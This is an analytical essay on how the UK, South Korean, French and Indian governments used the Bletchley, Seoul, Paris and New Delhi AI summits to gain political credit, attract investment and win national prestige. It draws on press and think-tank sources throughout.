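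The decision to invite China was harder. Foreign-policy hawks in Sunak's own party objected, and he raised the matter himself at the Royal Society: "And yes – we've invited China." He argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. He presented the invitation as another case of choosing the right thing over the easy one, and so used a dispute among Conservatives to support his slogan.

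In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak recalled that some people had said he should not invite China and others that he could never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. China's endorsement of the declaration clearly proved the second group wrong, but it did not answer the first group, who objected to dealing with Beijing at all.

The signature mattered a great deal to Sunak's staff. Hayward (2023), in *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, quoted a Downing Street insider who thought that getting the United States, the EU and China into one room to start the conversation was "incredible". Hayward agreed that it was a diplomatic success but wondered if Britain was becoming another Geneva or Reykjavik, a place where larger countries meet to settle things between themselves. Martin thought Sunak was right to invite China, because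 rules without China's signature could hardly be called global and excluding China would not have slowed its work on AI. He presumed that Sunak had secured American consent first. If so, Sunak was bargaining with both Washington and the hawks at home, as in Putnam's two-level game.

On the second day, ten countries and the EU, all friendly to Britain, reached a more demanding agreement with AI companies to cooperate on testing new models before release. Sunak called the group "like-minded governments", and it did not include China. By keeping the declaration broad and limiting the testing agreement to this group, he could announce a text that China supported without having to persuade China to accept the tests.

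### The closing statement

The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reported that, before the summit, a government insider had told the Financial Times that the organisers wanted four results: a communiqué signed by both the United States and China, an AI safety institute, an international panel to study the risks and the name of the next host. They got all four. Britain could set up the institute alone, and Sunak announced it a week before the summit, but the communiqué needed the consent of other governments and could have failed until the last moment.

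Sunak claimed four achievements for the summit on 2 November. He said that governments had agreed for the first time on the nature of AI's risks, that they had backed an expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that some had agreed with companies on testing, and that South Korea and France would hold further summits. He credited both the country and himself, saying "The UK is proud to have brought the world together" but also "That is why I called this Summit". He attributed the testing agreement to "the decision that I have taken – along with Vice President Kamala Harris" to set up safety institutes. His largest claim was that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity".

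Downing Street also had to defend the guest list. Biden, Macron, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau all stayed away, and The Week reported that the government denied this was a snub. It pointed to the attendance of Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. These were senior guests, but a host that treats attendance as a measure of prestige can also be judged by which leaders stay away. The government also denied that Washington's own AI announcements that week had overshadowed the summit.

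### The interview with Elon Musk

After the press conference Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, who owned the social network X and an AI company. He had advertised the event with a video in which the number on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte, who runs a non-profit that teaches the public about AI, told PoliticsHome that she had taken it for a joke (*AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*). She objected that the government was handing "the seat of democracy" to a private firm.

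Most of the other criticism concerned how the interview made Sunak look. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, found it "oddly deferential". Musk said that work would become optional and that AI could replace human friendship, and Sunak challenged neither claim. He also asked Musk to endorse the decision to invite China, and Musk did. Martin, who admired the summit, called the interview a silly decision that would give satirists material for years. A commentator for GZERO Media, in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, thought Sunak looked like "a proud student".

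The timing was a mistake even if the only aim was publicity. The press conference was Sunak's chance to be seen announcing the results, but he followed it almost immediately with an event where he shared the stage with someone more famous.

Sunak defended himself in a BBC interview the day before, saying that Musk had invested in AI and warned of its risks for over a decade, so he had something valuable to contribute. He added that Musk was only one of several chief executives at the summit and that governments would have to work with the companies. This is a good reason for inviting Musk, but it doesn't explain why the prime minister should ask the questions himself, or why he should do it on Musk's own platform. Some MPs made this distinction. A Labour shadow minister told PoliticsHome that the government could not avoid dealing with Musk, but that a question-and-answer session to promote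 his platform and Sunak's next job was "sycophantic and desperate". The remark about a job was speculation by a political opponent, and people at a fringe event in London said much the same without offering evidence.

Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, suspected that the government cared more about being seen to take part than about asking the questions that mattered to people, since a prime minister serious about policy would have invited someone else. One interview is weak evidence for that, and the same government had spent months negotiating access to models, work that most voters would never hear about.

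### Leadership abroad and no new law at home

At the Royal Society, Sunak also said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." He called this a point of principle, because Britain believed in innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The state would first learn to test the models. Newswav (2023) reported that he went slightly further at the end of the summit, saying that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but that for now governments could move faster without legislation.

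In June, Sunak had wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, but by October he was declining to introduce any domestically. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". He had an interest in saying so, because Britain was promoting itself as the lighter alternative to his law. Sunak also had critics in his own party, including Jeremy Wright, a former Conservative digital minister, who supported the search for international consensus but expected it to form only around very broad principles. AIPressRoom's *Britain’s Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess* quotes him as saying that a government would probably have to act nationally first.

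Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but a scientist whose reaction the Science Media Centre published replied that he seemed content to let them go on doing so. The government's answer was to have its new institute test the models instead. This addressed the question of who did the testing, but no law required companies to submit models or act on the results. The institute therefore depended on their goodwill, as officials had already learned from the argument over weights.

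"Not rushing to regulate" was also a message to investors. Hayward described the strategy as light regulation and government investment, designed to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies. Sunak said openly at the Royal Society that making Britain a global leader in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". In the same speech he praised Britain's tax and visa rules and said that all the leading AI companies had chosen the country for their European headquarters. ITPro Today reported that many researchers and campaigners thought the talk of distant catastrophes itself helped the industry by drawing attention away from laws about existing harms. Nobody has produced evidence that Sunak chose the topic for that reason.

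The two messages were more compatible than the critics allowed. Voters heard that the government was watching the companies, and the companies heard that the scrutiny would be friendly and carried out by experts. The government didn't have to deceive either group, because testing without legislation partly satisfied both. A bill would have made it much harder to please both, because it would have had to specify what companies must do and the consequences if they didn't.

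The Bletchley Declaration does not call for any specific regulation. This is weak evidence that Britain diluted the text to win China's signature or America's, because a government that had ruled out early legislation at home was in no position to ask 27 others for it. The law firm Taylor Wessing observed that the omission was in line with Britain's own policy paper of March 2023. In Putnam's terms, a text calling for new laws was outside Britain's own win-set. If the pursuit of credit did weaken the declaration on this point, Britain was probably trying to impress investors, and the wish for a long list of signatories had little to do with it.

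On the second day of the summit, Labour took the opposite position and proposed that companies should have to report to a regulator before training models above a certain level of capability. Hayward thought this suited the country's cautious mood better than Sunak's approach, though he noted that the details were unclear. Labour won the election in July 2024 but removed an AI bill from its first legislative programme at the last minute, GZERO Media reported. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues found that the new government had still not kept its promise to regulate the development of frontier models. Sunak's desire for a legacy cannot explain Labour's inaction. TIME offers a simpler explanation that applies to both parties: a British government has reason not to antagonise companies that could expand or withdraw an industry it is counting on for growth.

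### Verdicts at the time

On the day of the Royal Society speech, Gill had called the summit a gamble. He said it might fail because the guest list was narrow, Harris had confirmed only that day, and it was unclear if Britain, or a prime minister near the end of his term, had the stature to convene other powers. He gave Sunak credit for trying to establish the facts before proposing solutions. He said the gamble would have succeeded if, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an international scientific network, modelled on the UN's climate panel, that set the global agenda on AI.

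The week after the summit, Gill declared that the gamble had paid off. He was now judging the results against what had looked possible two weeks earlier, and by that standard the testing agreement, the institute, the expert panel, the report and the further summits were close to the best outcome available. Television coverage had also dwelt on driverless cars and cures for cancer, which suited Sunak's optimism about technology. But Gill called the summit "a brief success" that voters were unlikely to notice. He thought that British influence might already have peaked, and that other countries had "humoured" Britain's ambition to lead and might not do so again.

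Martin, who attended the first day, was the warmest of the expert judges. He conceded that the declaration was thin and that calling the conference a "summit" had raised false hopes of a binding text. His main argument was that without Bletchley there would have been no meeting of this kind, because no other country was competing to host one. He also thought that a fixed series of meetings would make officials and large companies produce something, because both work to deadlines. That is close to the political-will claim, but Martin's reasoning depends only on the meetings being scheduled, not on why a leader agreed to them. In response to the complaint that Washington had upstaged Sunak, he suggested that a more confident country would have congratulated itself on prompting a superpower to act.

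The harshest assessment came from Australia's Lowy Institute. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and found no advance on the AI ethics recommendation that all 193 UNESCO members had adopted in 2021. That comparison also undermines Sunak's emphasis on firsts, because China and many other states had already agreed on AI principles, but it is less damaging to his narrower claim about a shared statement of the risks. The institute expected more from the testing agreement, if the companies cooperated and the work began soon enough.

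Press coverage was divided, and much of it judged Sunak as well as the summit. A column in The Independent, which Gulf Today (2023) reprinted, argued that he had risked looking like "a doofus" in the national interest and had shown that "Britain still matters, despite Brexit". Perrigo (2023), reporting for TIME, found "limited, but meaningful, progress" and few details about the companies' promises.

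Civil society groups complained about the choice of subject and who attended. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, published an argument that the focus on frontier risks was disappointing and wasted Britain's influence. Donelan replied that nobody had yet done in-depth international work "solely on the Frontier". The critics answered that well-funded organisations, many with ties to technology companies, were already doing that work. Both statements can be true, because Donelan was talking about governments and her critics were talking about research and advocacy.

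The government's list of attendees named 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry. Stilgoe accepted that officials had listened to early complaints about the narrow range of interests represented. A person familiar with the matter told ITPro Today that Harris's office in the US had also helped to get civil society leaders invited.

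## South Korea and France present themselves as AI centres

South Korea and France hosted the next summits in a series that people associated with Britain and frontier safety. Neither country stood to gain much by repeating the Bletchley summit, and both had AI industries to promote. In Seoul, President Yoon Suk Yeol kept safety on the agenda and added two other goals. In Paris, Macron went further and built his summit around investment and the uses of AI.

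### Yoon's plan to join the top three

Yoon wanted South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, a goal his government called "AI G3". On 9 April 2024, six weeks before the summit, he told ministers and chip executives that 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) would go into AI and AI chips by 2027. He said South Korea had dominated the memory chip market for thirty years and that he wanted it to do the same with AI chips. The summit was already part of this industrial policy. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted*, Yoon meant to use it to strengthen the country's leadership on ethical standards. A chart of the G3 plan from PACST, the presidential advisory council on science and technology, lists leadership on ethical norms beside investment, training and expansion abroad.

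The meeting took place the day before South Koreans elected a new National Assembly. The timing may not have been political, since an earthquake in Taiwan had just halted some production at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The opposition kept the majority it had held since 2020, so Yoon still needed its votes to pass laws and budgets, as he had since taking office in 2022. He did not need its approval to chair a meeting of world leaders.

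Yoon's aides briefed reporters on the summit on 20 May, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's report on Daum News, *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. Park Sang-ook, his secretary for science, expected the summit to give South Korea leadership on AI norms, which would increase its influence and prepare it to join the G3. Leadership on norms is only loosely connected to joining the G3, because a country can help write the rules for AI without building much of it. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said that hosting the summit showed how widely the world had recognised Yoon's digital initiatives and the strength of South Korean companies.

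These initiatives were a speech in New York in 2022, another in Paris in 2023 and a "Digital Bill of Rights" that the government published that September. Yoon (2024) listed them again for the other leaders in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*. At a forum the next day, a speaker for South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Opening Remarks* that the forum also stemmed from Yoon's Paris speech. This closely fits the definition of credit-claiming, because the officials attributed an international meeting to Yoon's foresight, though Britain had started the series.

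### What the wider agenda cost

The organisers left "safety" out of the summit's title but made it one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. The innovation goal suited South Korea, which sells chips and wants to sell more. Inclusivity, meaning that people should benefit from AI regardless of where they live or what they earn, gave the country something to offer those with no AI industry. Wang said that participants would discuss what AI could contribute to humanity as well as its risks.

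Some people thought the extra topics made the summit redundant. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that sceptics were still complaining in April that these topics diluted what made Bletchley unusual, and its analysts saw some merit in the complaint. Many other bodies already discussed innovation and inclusion. The sceptics could also cite doubts about attendance. At the end of April, IAPP's *Second global AI Safety Summit drawing less global interest* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that Canada and the Netherlands had declined invitations and that senior EU and US officials were unsure whether they would attend.

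Safety still featured in the results despite the wider agenda. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. South Korea, Japan and Canada had by then all announced plans for their own institutes, and CSIS considered Seoul the point at which the idea reached international scale. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, adds that the ministers' statement dealt with the use of AI in developing chemical weapons. His description matches the statement's text, but his praise for South Korea as a facilitator deserves some caution because he works for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which is registered in Washington as an agent of a South Korean public corporation.

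The summit series lost mainly its distinctiveness in Seoul. After South Korea added two subjects, France, the next host, could add more and treat safety as one item among several.

### Two pledges by companies

On the first day, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below a set threshold. Two of the companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, were South Korean. The others included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

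South Korean companies were much more prominent the next day. At a forum that South Korea ran alongside the ministers' meeting, fourteen companies announced a "Seoul AI Business Pledge", six of them South Korean: Samsung, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reports that the signatories would label AI-generated content with watermarks, share good practice on safety and work on international standards. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called the pledge voluntary. It required less of the companies than the previous day's commitments, which could in principle have stopped a product, but it served the host by putting domestic telephone and internet companies on the same list as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

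The chairman of Samsung and the founder of Naver also joined the leaders' session, along with Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their attendance helped Yoon's G3 campaign regardless of what anyone said at the session. He could show the public that foreign governments treated South Korean executives as leading figures in AI, and show the executives how his diplomacy benefited them.

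### How Britain and South Korea divided the credit

Yoon and Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session and published a joint article in the JoongAng Ilbo in South Korea and the *i* newspaper in Britain. The two governments then gave their publics different accounts of how the two summits were related.

British ministers presented the Seoul summit as a continuation of their own success. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Sunak said that Bletchley had been "a great success" and that Britain and South Korea were continuing it. Donelan said she was still galvanising other nations and making use of "the Bletchley Effect". In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, she recalled announcing the world's first AI safety institute and said that other nations had "followed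 this call to arms". Lee Jong-ho was more modest in the first release, crediting the companies with establishing the commitments in collaboration with the two governments and saying that no single country could ensure AI safety.

In South Korea, Yoon thanked Sunak and acknowledged that Britain and the United States had led on safety institutes. But Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports his closing argument that the Seoul Declaration raised the ministers' agreement from Bletchley Park to a higher level because it was an agreement between leaders. His office added that the summit series was now the only forum where leaders discussed AI governance as a whole.

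This claim has some merit. Macron, Scholz and Trudeau had stayed away from Bletchley Park, and all three took part in the Seoul session. But they did so by video, which requires much less commitment than travelling. Yoon's leaders' declaration had the support of more senior people than the Bletchley Declaration, but of fewer governments, with only ten countries and the EU behind it. China could not have joined them because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' session.

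The British and South Korean accounts are hard to reconcile, since Britain's treats Seoul as proof of British influence and South Korea's treats Bletchley as a first draft. This caused no visible trouble between the hosts, probably because few people in either country read both. Co-hosts can each claim most of the credit when they address different audiences. But South Korea had some difficulty getting its version into its own press. Daum News' *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul* relied on a British government statement for its account of the company commitments.

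Civil society groups complained about both governments. In its *Data Policy Digest* (2024), Connected by Data, a British campaign group that had protested at its exclusion from Bletchley, welcomed the attention to social and environmental questions. But it said the organisers had again sidelined civil society in favour of companies and governments, and that South Korean groups had similar complaints.

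### An election on the second day

On 22 May, while Donelan was in Seoul for the ministers' session, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. DW's *UK's Rishi Sunak calls general election for July 4* (2024) describes a day of rumours in London and then a short speech outside 10 Downing Street in pouring rain. He spoke after midnight Seoul time, when the ministers had finished.

The announcement must have taken space from the summit in the British news, but the available evidence is indirect. On the first day, British outlets were still covering the subject. LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024) reported Donelan's view that international cooperation would help Britain draft its own laws. The Guardian also published articles summing up the summit. On 3 June, Connected by Data doubted that AI would be a major issue in the campaign. The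 first technology issue to get attention had been children's safety online, and Labour had cancelled a major speech on technology that Keir Starmer was to give that day. Measuring the effect properly would require counting stories before and after the announcement, and allowing for the fact that Seoul, billed as a "mini summit", was getting less coverage than Bletchley anyway.

Sunak's speech asking for votes referred to technology only once, according to Connected by Data, when he warned that China wanted to dominate the century by "stealing a lead in technology". Although he had co-chaired a meeting of world leaders and announced a "world first" the day before, he mentioned neither. He presumably agreed with those who had said that AI diplomacy would not win him many votes. If so, something other than the election explains his interest in the summits, perhaps Britain's standing abroad or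 his own place in its history.

When ministers reported to Parliament on the Seoul summit, Labour spokespeople said that a Labour government would legally require companies to test their models, whereas the Conservatives relied on voluntary promises.

### What Yoon and his successor did with the Seoul Declaration

Yoon kept using the summit in domestic politics. On 26 September 2024 he launched a presidential committee on AI in the Seoul hotel where Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had played the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years earlier. The presidential office's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) records that he cited the Seoul Declaration among his achievements, then discussed a new computing centre and looser rules on copyright and privacy. Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* reports that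 he gave 2027 as the date for reaching the top three.

Yoon lost office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the election that followed. Lee kept Yoon's goal, although a successor who gets no credit for a project might have been expected to drop it. Financial News' *It's a Survival Strategy That Will Determine Korea's Future* (2025) quotes him calling a place in the top three a "core survival strategy" at the launch of his own committee, which had a slightly different name from Yoon's. Later that month, in *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, he spoke of the declaration that "we adopted" in Seoul. Citing a declaration is easy, so this is weak evidence that the summit had lasting effects. It does suggest that some of the prestige from hosting belongs to the country, and that a new leader can use it without mentioning the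 old one.

### From "safety" to "action"

France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" by the time of the Seoul summit, and it appears in the Seoul Declaration, as published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics, and Macron had recently spoken of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. After the Paris summit, CSIS interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI and found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents.

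The collapse of Macron's position in parliament cannot explain why he dropped the word "safety" from the Paris summit's title, because the title was chosen first. He had governed without an absolute majority since 2022, but his position collapsed only after he dissolved the National Assembly on 9 June 2024, nearly three weeks after the Seoul Declaration had named the summit. Voters returned an Assembly that no group controlled. Deputies brought down one prime minister, Michel Barnier, in December. His successor, François Bayrou, forced the budget through without a vote and survived a motion of no confidence on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened. These events may explain why Macron made so much of the summit. He could not rely on the Assembly to pass his laws, but he could receive foreign leaders and announce what companies planned to build without needing a vote.

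France held the summit in the Grand Palais, a setting that suited the new title. The vast glass-roofed hall was built for the world's fair of 1900 and restored in time for the 2024 Paris Olympics, while Britain's venue had recalled secret wartime work. France also invited more than a thousand people, where Britain had capped attendance at a hundred. CSIS thought the size of the gathering made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and investment. If that is right, the French government accepted a weaker negotiation in exchange for a better showcase, though it may also have doubted that a small meeting would have agreed on much.

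France could point to around 590 AI start-ups, which raised around €3 billion in 2022, according to figures from the industry association France Digitale cited by DFRLab. The best known was Mistral AI, which makes large language models. Its founder had also taken part in the Seoul session.

### Macron on television and in the Grand Palais

On the evening before the summit, Macron announced the €109 billion of investment in a television interview with the public channel France 2 and the Indian outlet Firstpost. The interview let him address viewers both at home and in India, which co-chaired the summit. He called the sum France's equivalent of Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI data centres in the United States that Donald Trump had announced at the White House on 21 January with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

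The comparison is arithmetically sound. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so a French plan equal to Stargate per person would total roughly $100 billion, slightly less than Macron's figure. Relative to the size of each economy, the French sum was about twice as large. By making the comparison, Macron also told viewers that France was in the same contest as the United States, which they might have doubted if he had given the number alone. He also followed Trump's method of announcing money that mostly belongs to private investors. One of those investors, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, was backing both plans.

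Macron's main argument to investors was France's electricity supply. Data centres need a great deal of electricity at all hours, and France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants, which emit very little carbon. At the Grand Palais he joked that France had no need to "drill, baby, drill", Trump's slogan on oil drilling, because it could "plug, baby, plug". His government had identified 35 sites for data centres. Macron could fairly claim credit for putting the nuclear plants to use, but earlier governments had built nearly all of the reactors, and he had himself closed two, at Fessenheim, in 2020. He changed course in 2022 and announced plans for six new reactors, none of which was close to producing power in 2025.

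Macron also cited a more recent success, promising that France would adopt "the Notre Dame strategy" for AI, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *AI Summit For Action Day 1*. The cathedral had reopened two months earlier, within about five years of the fire that nearly destroyed it, and Macron had staked his reputation on that deadline when many experts thought it impossible. The example suited a president accused of being unable to govern. It was also an argument about rules, because parliament had passed a special law allowing exemptions from the usual procedures to speed up the work.

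### Europe as more than a regulator

The first bans under the EU's AI Act had taken effect on 2 February, a week before the summit, and American companies and politicians were saying that Europe regulated technology invented elsewhere. Macron wanted to answer them without rejecting European law. He told delegates that the summit was "a wake-up call for our European strategy", called for simpler rules, and asked European customers to buy European products.

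CSIS noted that when Macron described a European model of AI, he spoke of protecting intellectual property, creativity and children, but did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, the terms on which the European Commission had based its approach since 2020. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was also optimistic, saying that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". The change of tone was therefore not limited to one president with domestic problems. France had held similar views for some time. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace some of the AI Act's planned rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, which would have suited Mistral.

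O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, who write a newsletter about French technology companies, describe the first day differently. They report that France and Germany led the calls for strong safety rules, while Britain and some Nordic countries warned against regulating too much. Both accounts may be accurate, since a panel discussion and a president's speech serve different purposes. But the speech reached far more people, and investors who heard it would have concluded that France wanted fewer obstacles.

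### A trade show, or a wider summit

Critics thought the French summit had turned from a diplomatic meeting into a trade show. Some 100 side events surrounded it over about ten days, and companies used the main side event to announce deals, including a partnership between Mistral and the defence company Helsing and another that brought OpenAI's technology to the palace of Versailles. Many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had published the frameworks they promised, but CSIS found that none presented its framework at the event. They talked about innovation and displayed new products instead. Specialists discussed the loss of human control over AI at side events, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appeared frequently, and CSIS described them as attending an entirely separate summit.

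The complaints came from people who disagreed on many other issues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the declaration vague and urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The organisers argued that the earlier summits had been too narrow. They said AI was already affecting jobs, culture and public services everywhere, so people from more countries and professions should have a say in it, and governments should help build AI that serves the public as well as AI that earns a profit. The programme gives this argument some support, with seven panels on the first day on subjects including work, creativity, security and governance. Nine countries backed the public interest AI initiative, and China, which was on neither of the Seoul lists, endorsed the final statement.

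On participation, the defence is stronger for countries than for other groups. Delegates from more than 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 30 at Bletchley Park, and most of the newcomers had never attended such a meeting. But a DFRLab analyst described how hard it was for civil society groups to get in. DFRLab also found that governments did not deal directly with anyone else on the first day and that they alone shaped the communiqué. The other people France had invited in the name of inclusion could speak on panels.

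The public-interest AI programme is a better answer to the critics, because it had named backers and did not obviously help French companies sell anything. It also suited France's interests, since a country without a company the size of Google or OpenAI benefits if more of the technology is open and shared. The organisers could still have been sincere, but the programme and the trade show both served the national aim of giving France a leading place in an industry that American companies dominated.

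## India, the New Delhi summit and leadership of the Global South

India co-chaired the Paris summit, and a year later it took the French argument about inclusion further. Narendra Modi's government presented the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 as the first in the series held in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. India focused on who would be able to use advanced AI, whereas Britain had focused on making it safe and France on attracting investment in it.

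### AI as a shared resource

India argued that AI should be a shared resource and that a few companies in a few countries controlled too much of it. The complaint was well founded. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres and that 37 percent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 percent of people worldwide. It also reports that frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles have gained influence without most developing countries taking part.

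The New Delhi declaration expresses the theme in Sanskrit, with "Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya" (welfare for all, happiness for all) in its preamble and "Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam" (the world is one family) in its passage on access to AI. The summit's three themes of people, planet and progress were called "sutras", or concise sayings. Its seven "chakras", each with its own working group, took their name from the body's energy centres in Indian philosophy, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* from MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry. This vocabulary required nothing of the endorsers, and it let the government show Indians that ninety countries had accepted a document written in India's own idiom.

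The second motto was also the theme of India's 2023 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Modi spent much of that year presenting himself as a spokesman for developing countries, and the African Union became a permanent member of the G20 at that year's summit in New Delhi. G20 leaders also welcomed an Indian plan for an online repository of digital public infrastructure, such as the identity and payment systems that India wanted other governments to copy. In 2026 India reused the motto and proposed repositories for AI as well.

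### What India wanted for others and for itself

On behalf of developing countries, India asked for affordable access to the computing power, data and trained models needed to build AI. Before the summit, MP-IDSA supported this aim but found the plan for reaching it vague. It urged India to lead countries with spare computing power in creating a shared pool for researchers in the Global South. It also wanted governments to share health records, satellite images of crops and other data useful for development.

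The declaration includes no such pool. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They also take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The text does not commit any government to provide money, chips or data.

MP-IDSA was more specific about India's interests. It wanted international technical standards to favour cheap Indian methods such as Kompact AI, which runs models on ordinary processors. It warned India against accepting international rules that conflicted with Indian law, and feared that rich countries would use talk of "responsible AI" as an excuse to deny technology to poorer ones. According to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*, one of the repositories could help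 countries like India export AI products as well as services. The government also wanted investment, and ministers claimed pledges of $200 billion to $250 billion.

Some of these aims would also help other developing countries. Kenya, for example, has as much reason as India to fear being denied technology. But India also wanted to sell AI to these countries, and a supplier's interests differ from its customers'. The difference is clearest in computing power. During the summit the Indian government said it would add 20,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to its existing 38,000. It was offering Indian start-ups subsidised access to these chips, but the declaration offered other countries no share of them.

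### Modi, the crowds and a world record

Ministers gave Modi credit for the summit from the start. In July 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the lower house of parliament that the summit matched Modi's vision of making technology accessible to all, according to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*. Modi opened the event on 16 February, spoke three days later, and posed on stage with the heads of the largest AI companies. He praised the products on display as examples of "Made in India strength".

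By the end Vaishnaw was making larger claims, saying that the world had accepted Modi's "human-centric AI vision" and that foreign countries' trust in India reflected "the success of our foreign policy". *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026), an official account from the IT ministry's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), attributes the phrase "guiding light" to him in its headline. Modi could leave much of the boasting to a minister, unlike Sunak, who had to praise his own decisions at Bletchley Park.

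The government supported these claims with very large attendance figures. About 600,000 people attended in person, according to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That figure probably counts visits, since press reports early in the week gave just over 250,000 registrations and someone who came on three days could easily count as three attendees. Even 250,000 people would make it by far the largest summit in the series. The summit was also cheap, as the government told parliament that it had spent 650 million rupees, or about $7 million, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

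India also set a Guinness World Record for the most pledges "for an AI responsibility campaign" in 24 hours. PIB's *Guinness Record Marks India's AI Resolve* (2026), a release from the government's press office, reports that 250,946 people made a valid pledge to use AI responsibly on 16 and 17 February. The category is narrow, and few others have probably attempted it. The organisers had set a target of only 5,000, although Vaishnaw said that colleges across the country were being mobilised.

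The campaign had some educational value, since people who took the pledge received access to AI courses along with a digital badge. Intel's Indian subsidiary helped run it. The host used the pledge and the declaration to earn credit in much the same way, by collecting agreement to a non-binding text and announcing the total. But unlike a declaration between governments, the pledge let ordinary Indians, most of them probably students, take part in the summit.

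### Queues, a robot dog and the opposition

*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to exhibitors, organisers cleared them out of the hall without warning around midday on the first day because Modi was coming to visit. The gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m., and the founder of an Indian company found that someone had stolen his devices in the meantime, though he later said police had recovered them. The visit gave Modi publicity but disrupted the Indian companies whose work he had come to promote.

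Police also closed whole roads so that leaders and executives could cross the city, which left speakers and journalists stuck in traffic. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international AI safety report, could not reach an event about it and spoke by a blurry video link instead. Attendees told Nolan that a "VIP culture" had made them feel like third-class citizens.

In its editorial *AI spectacle raises questions*, the newspaper DT Next complained about poor mobile data and cash-only food counters at the summit. The cash-only counters were particularly embarrassing because India promotes its digital payment system abroad as a model for other developing countries.

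The story that spread furthest was that staff at Galgotias University, near Delhi, had presented a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree as the university's own work. Indian authorities ordered the university to leave the exhibition (Roy 2026, *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*). The opposition Congress party said the government had made India a "laughing stock", and pointed out that Vaishnaw had shared the false claim online in a post he later deleted (described in Jett and Perlo 2026, *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle" at which Indian data was for sale and Chinese products were on show, according to The Statesman's *‘Truly embarrassing’*.

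Vaishnaw apologised for the first day but attributed the problems to unprecedented interest, according to The Quint's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises Following Criticism of AI Summit Chaos*. Officials then kept the exhibition open until 8 p.m., citing "huge enthusiasm" from delegates, National Herald reported in *Expo hours extended amid VIP visit chaos, robodog controversy* (2026). National Herald has links to the Congress party, but newspapers without such ties described the same problems.

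The government's answer was partly fair, because any organiser would have struggled with the crowds. But it also let ministers treat the overcrowding as proof of success, and it did not explain why the organisers had to empty the hall for the prime minister. Gandhi's description of the summit as "disorganised" is well supported. His phrase "PR spectacle" is a claim about motive from Modi's chief opponent, and the commercial deals and the chakras' months of work count against it.

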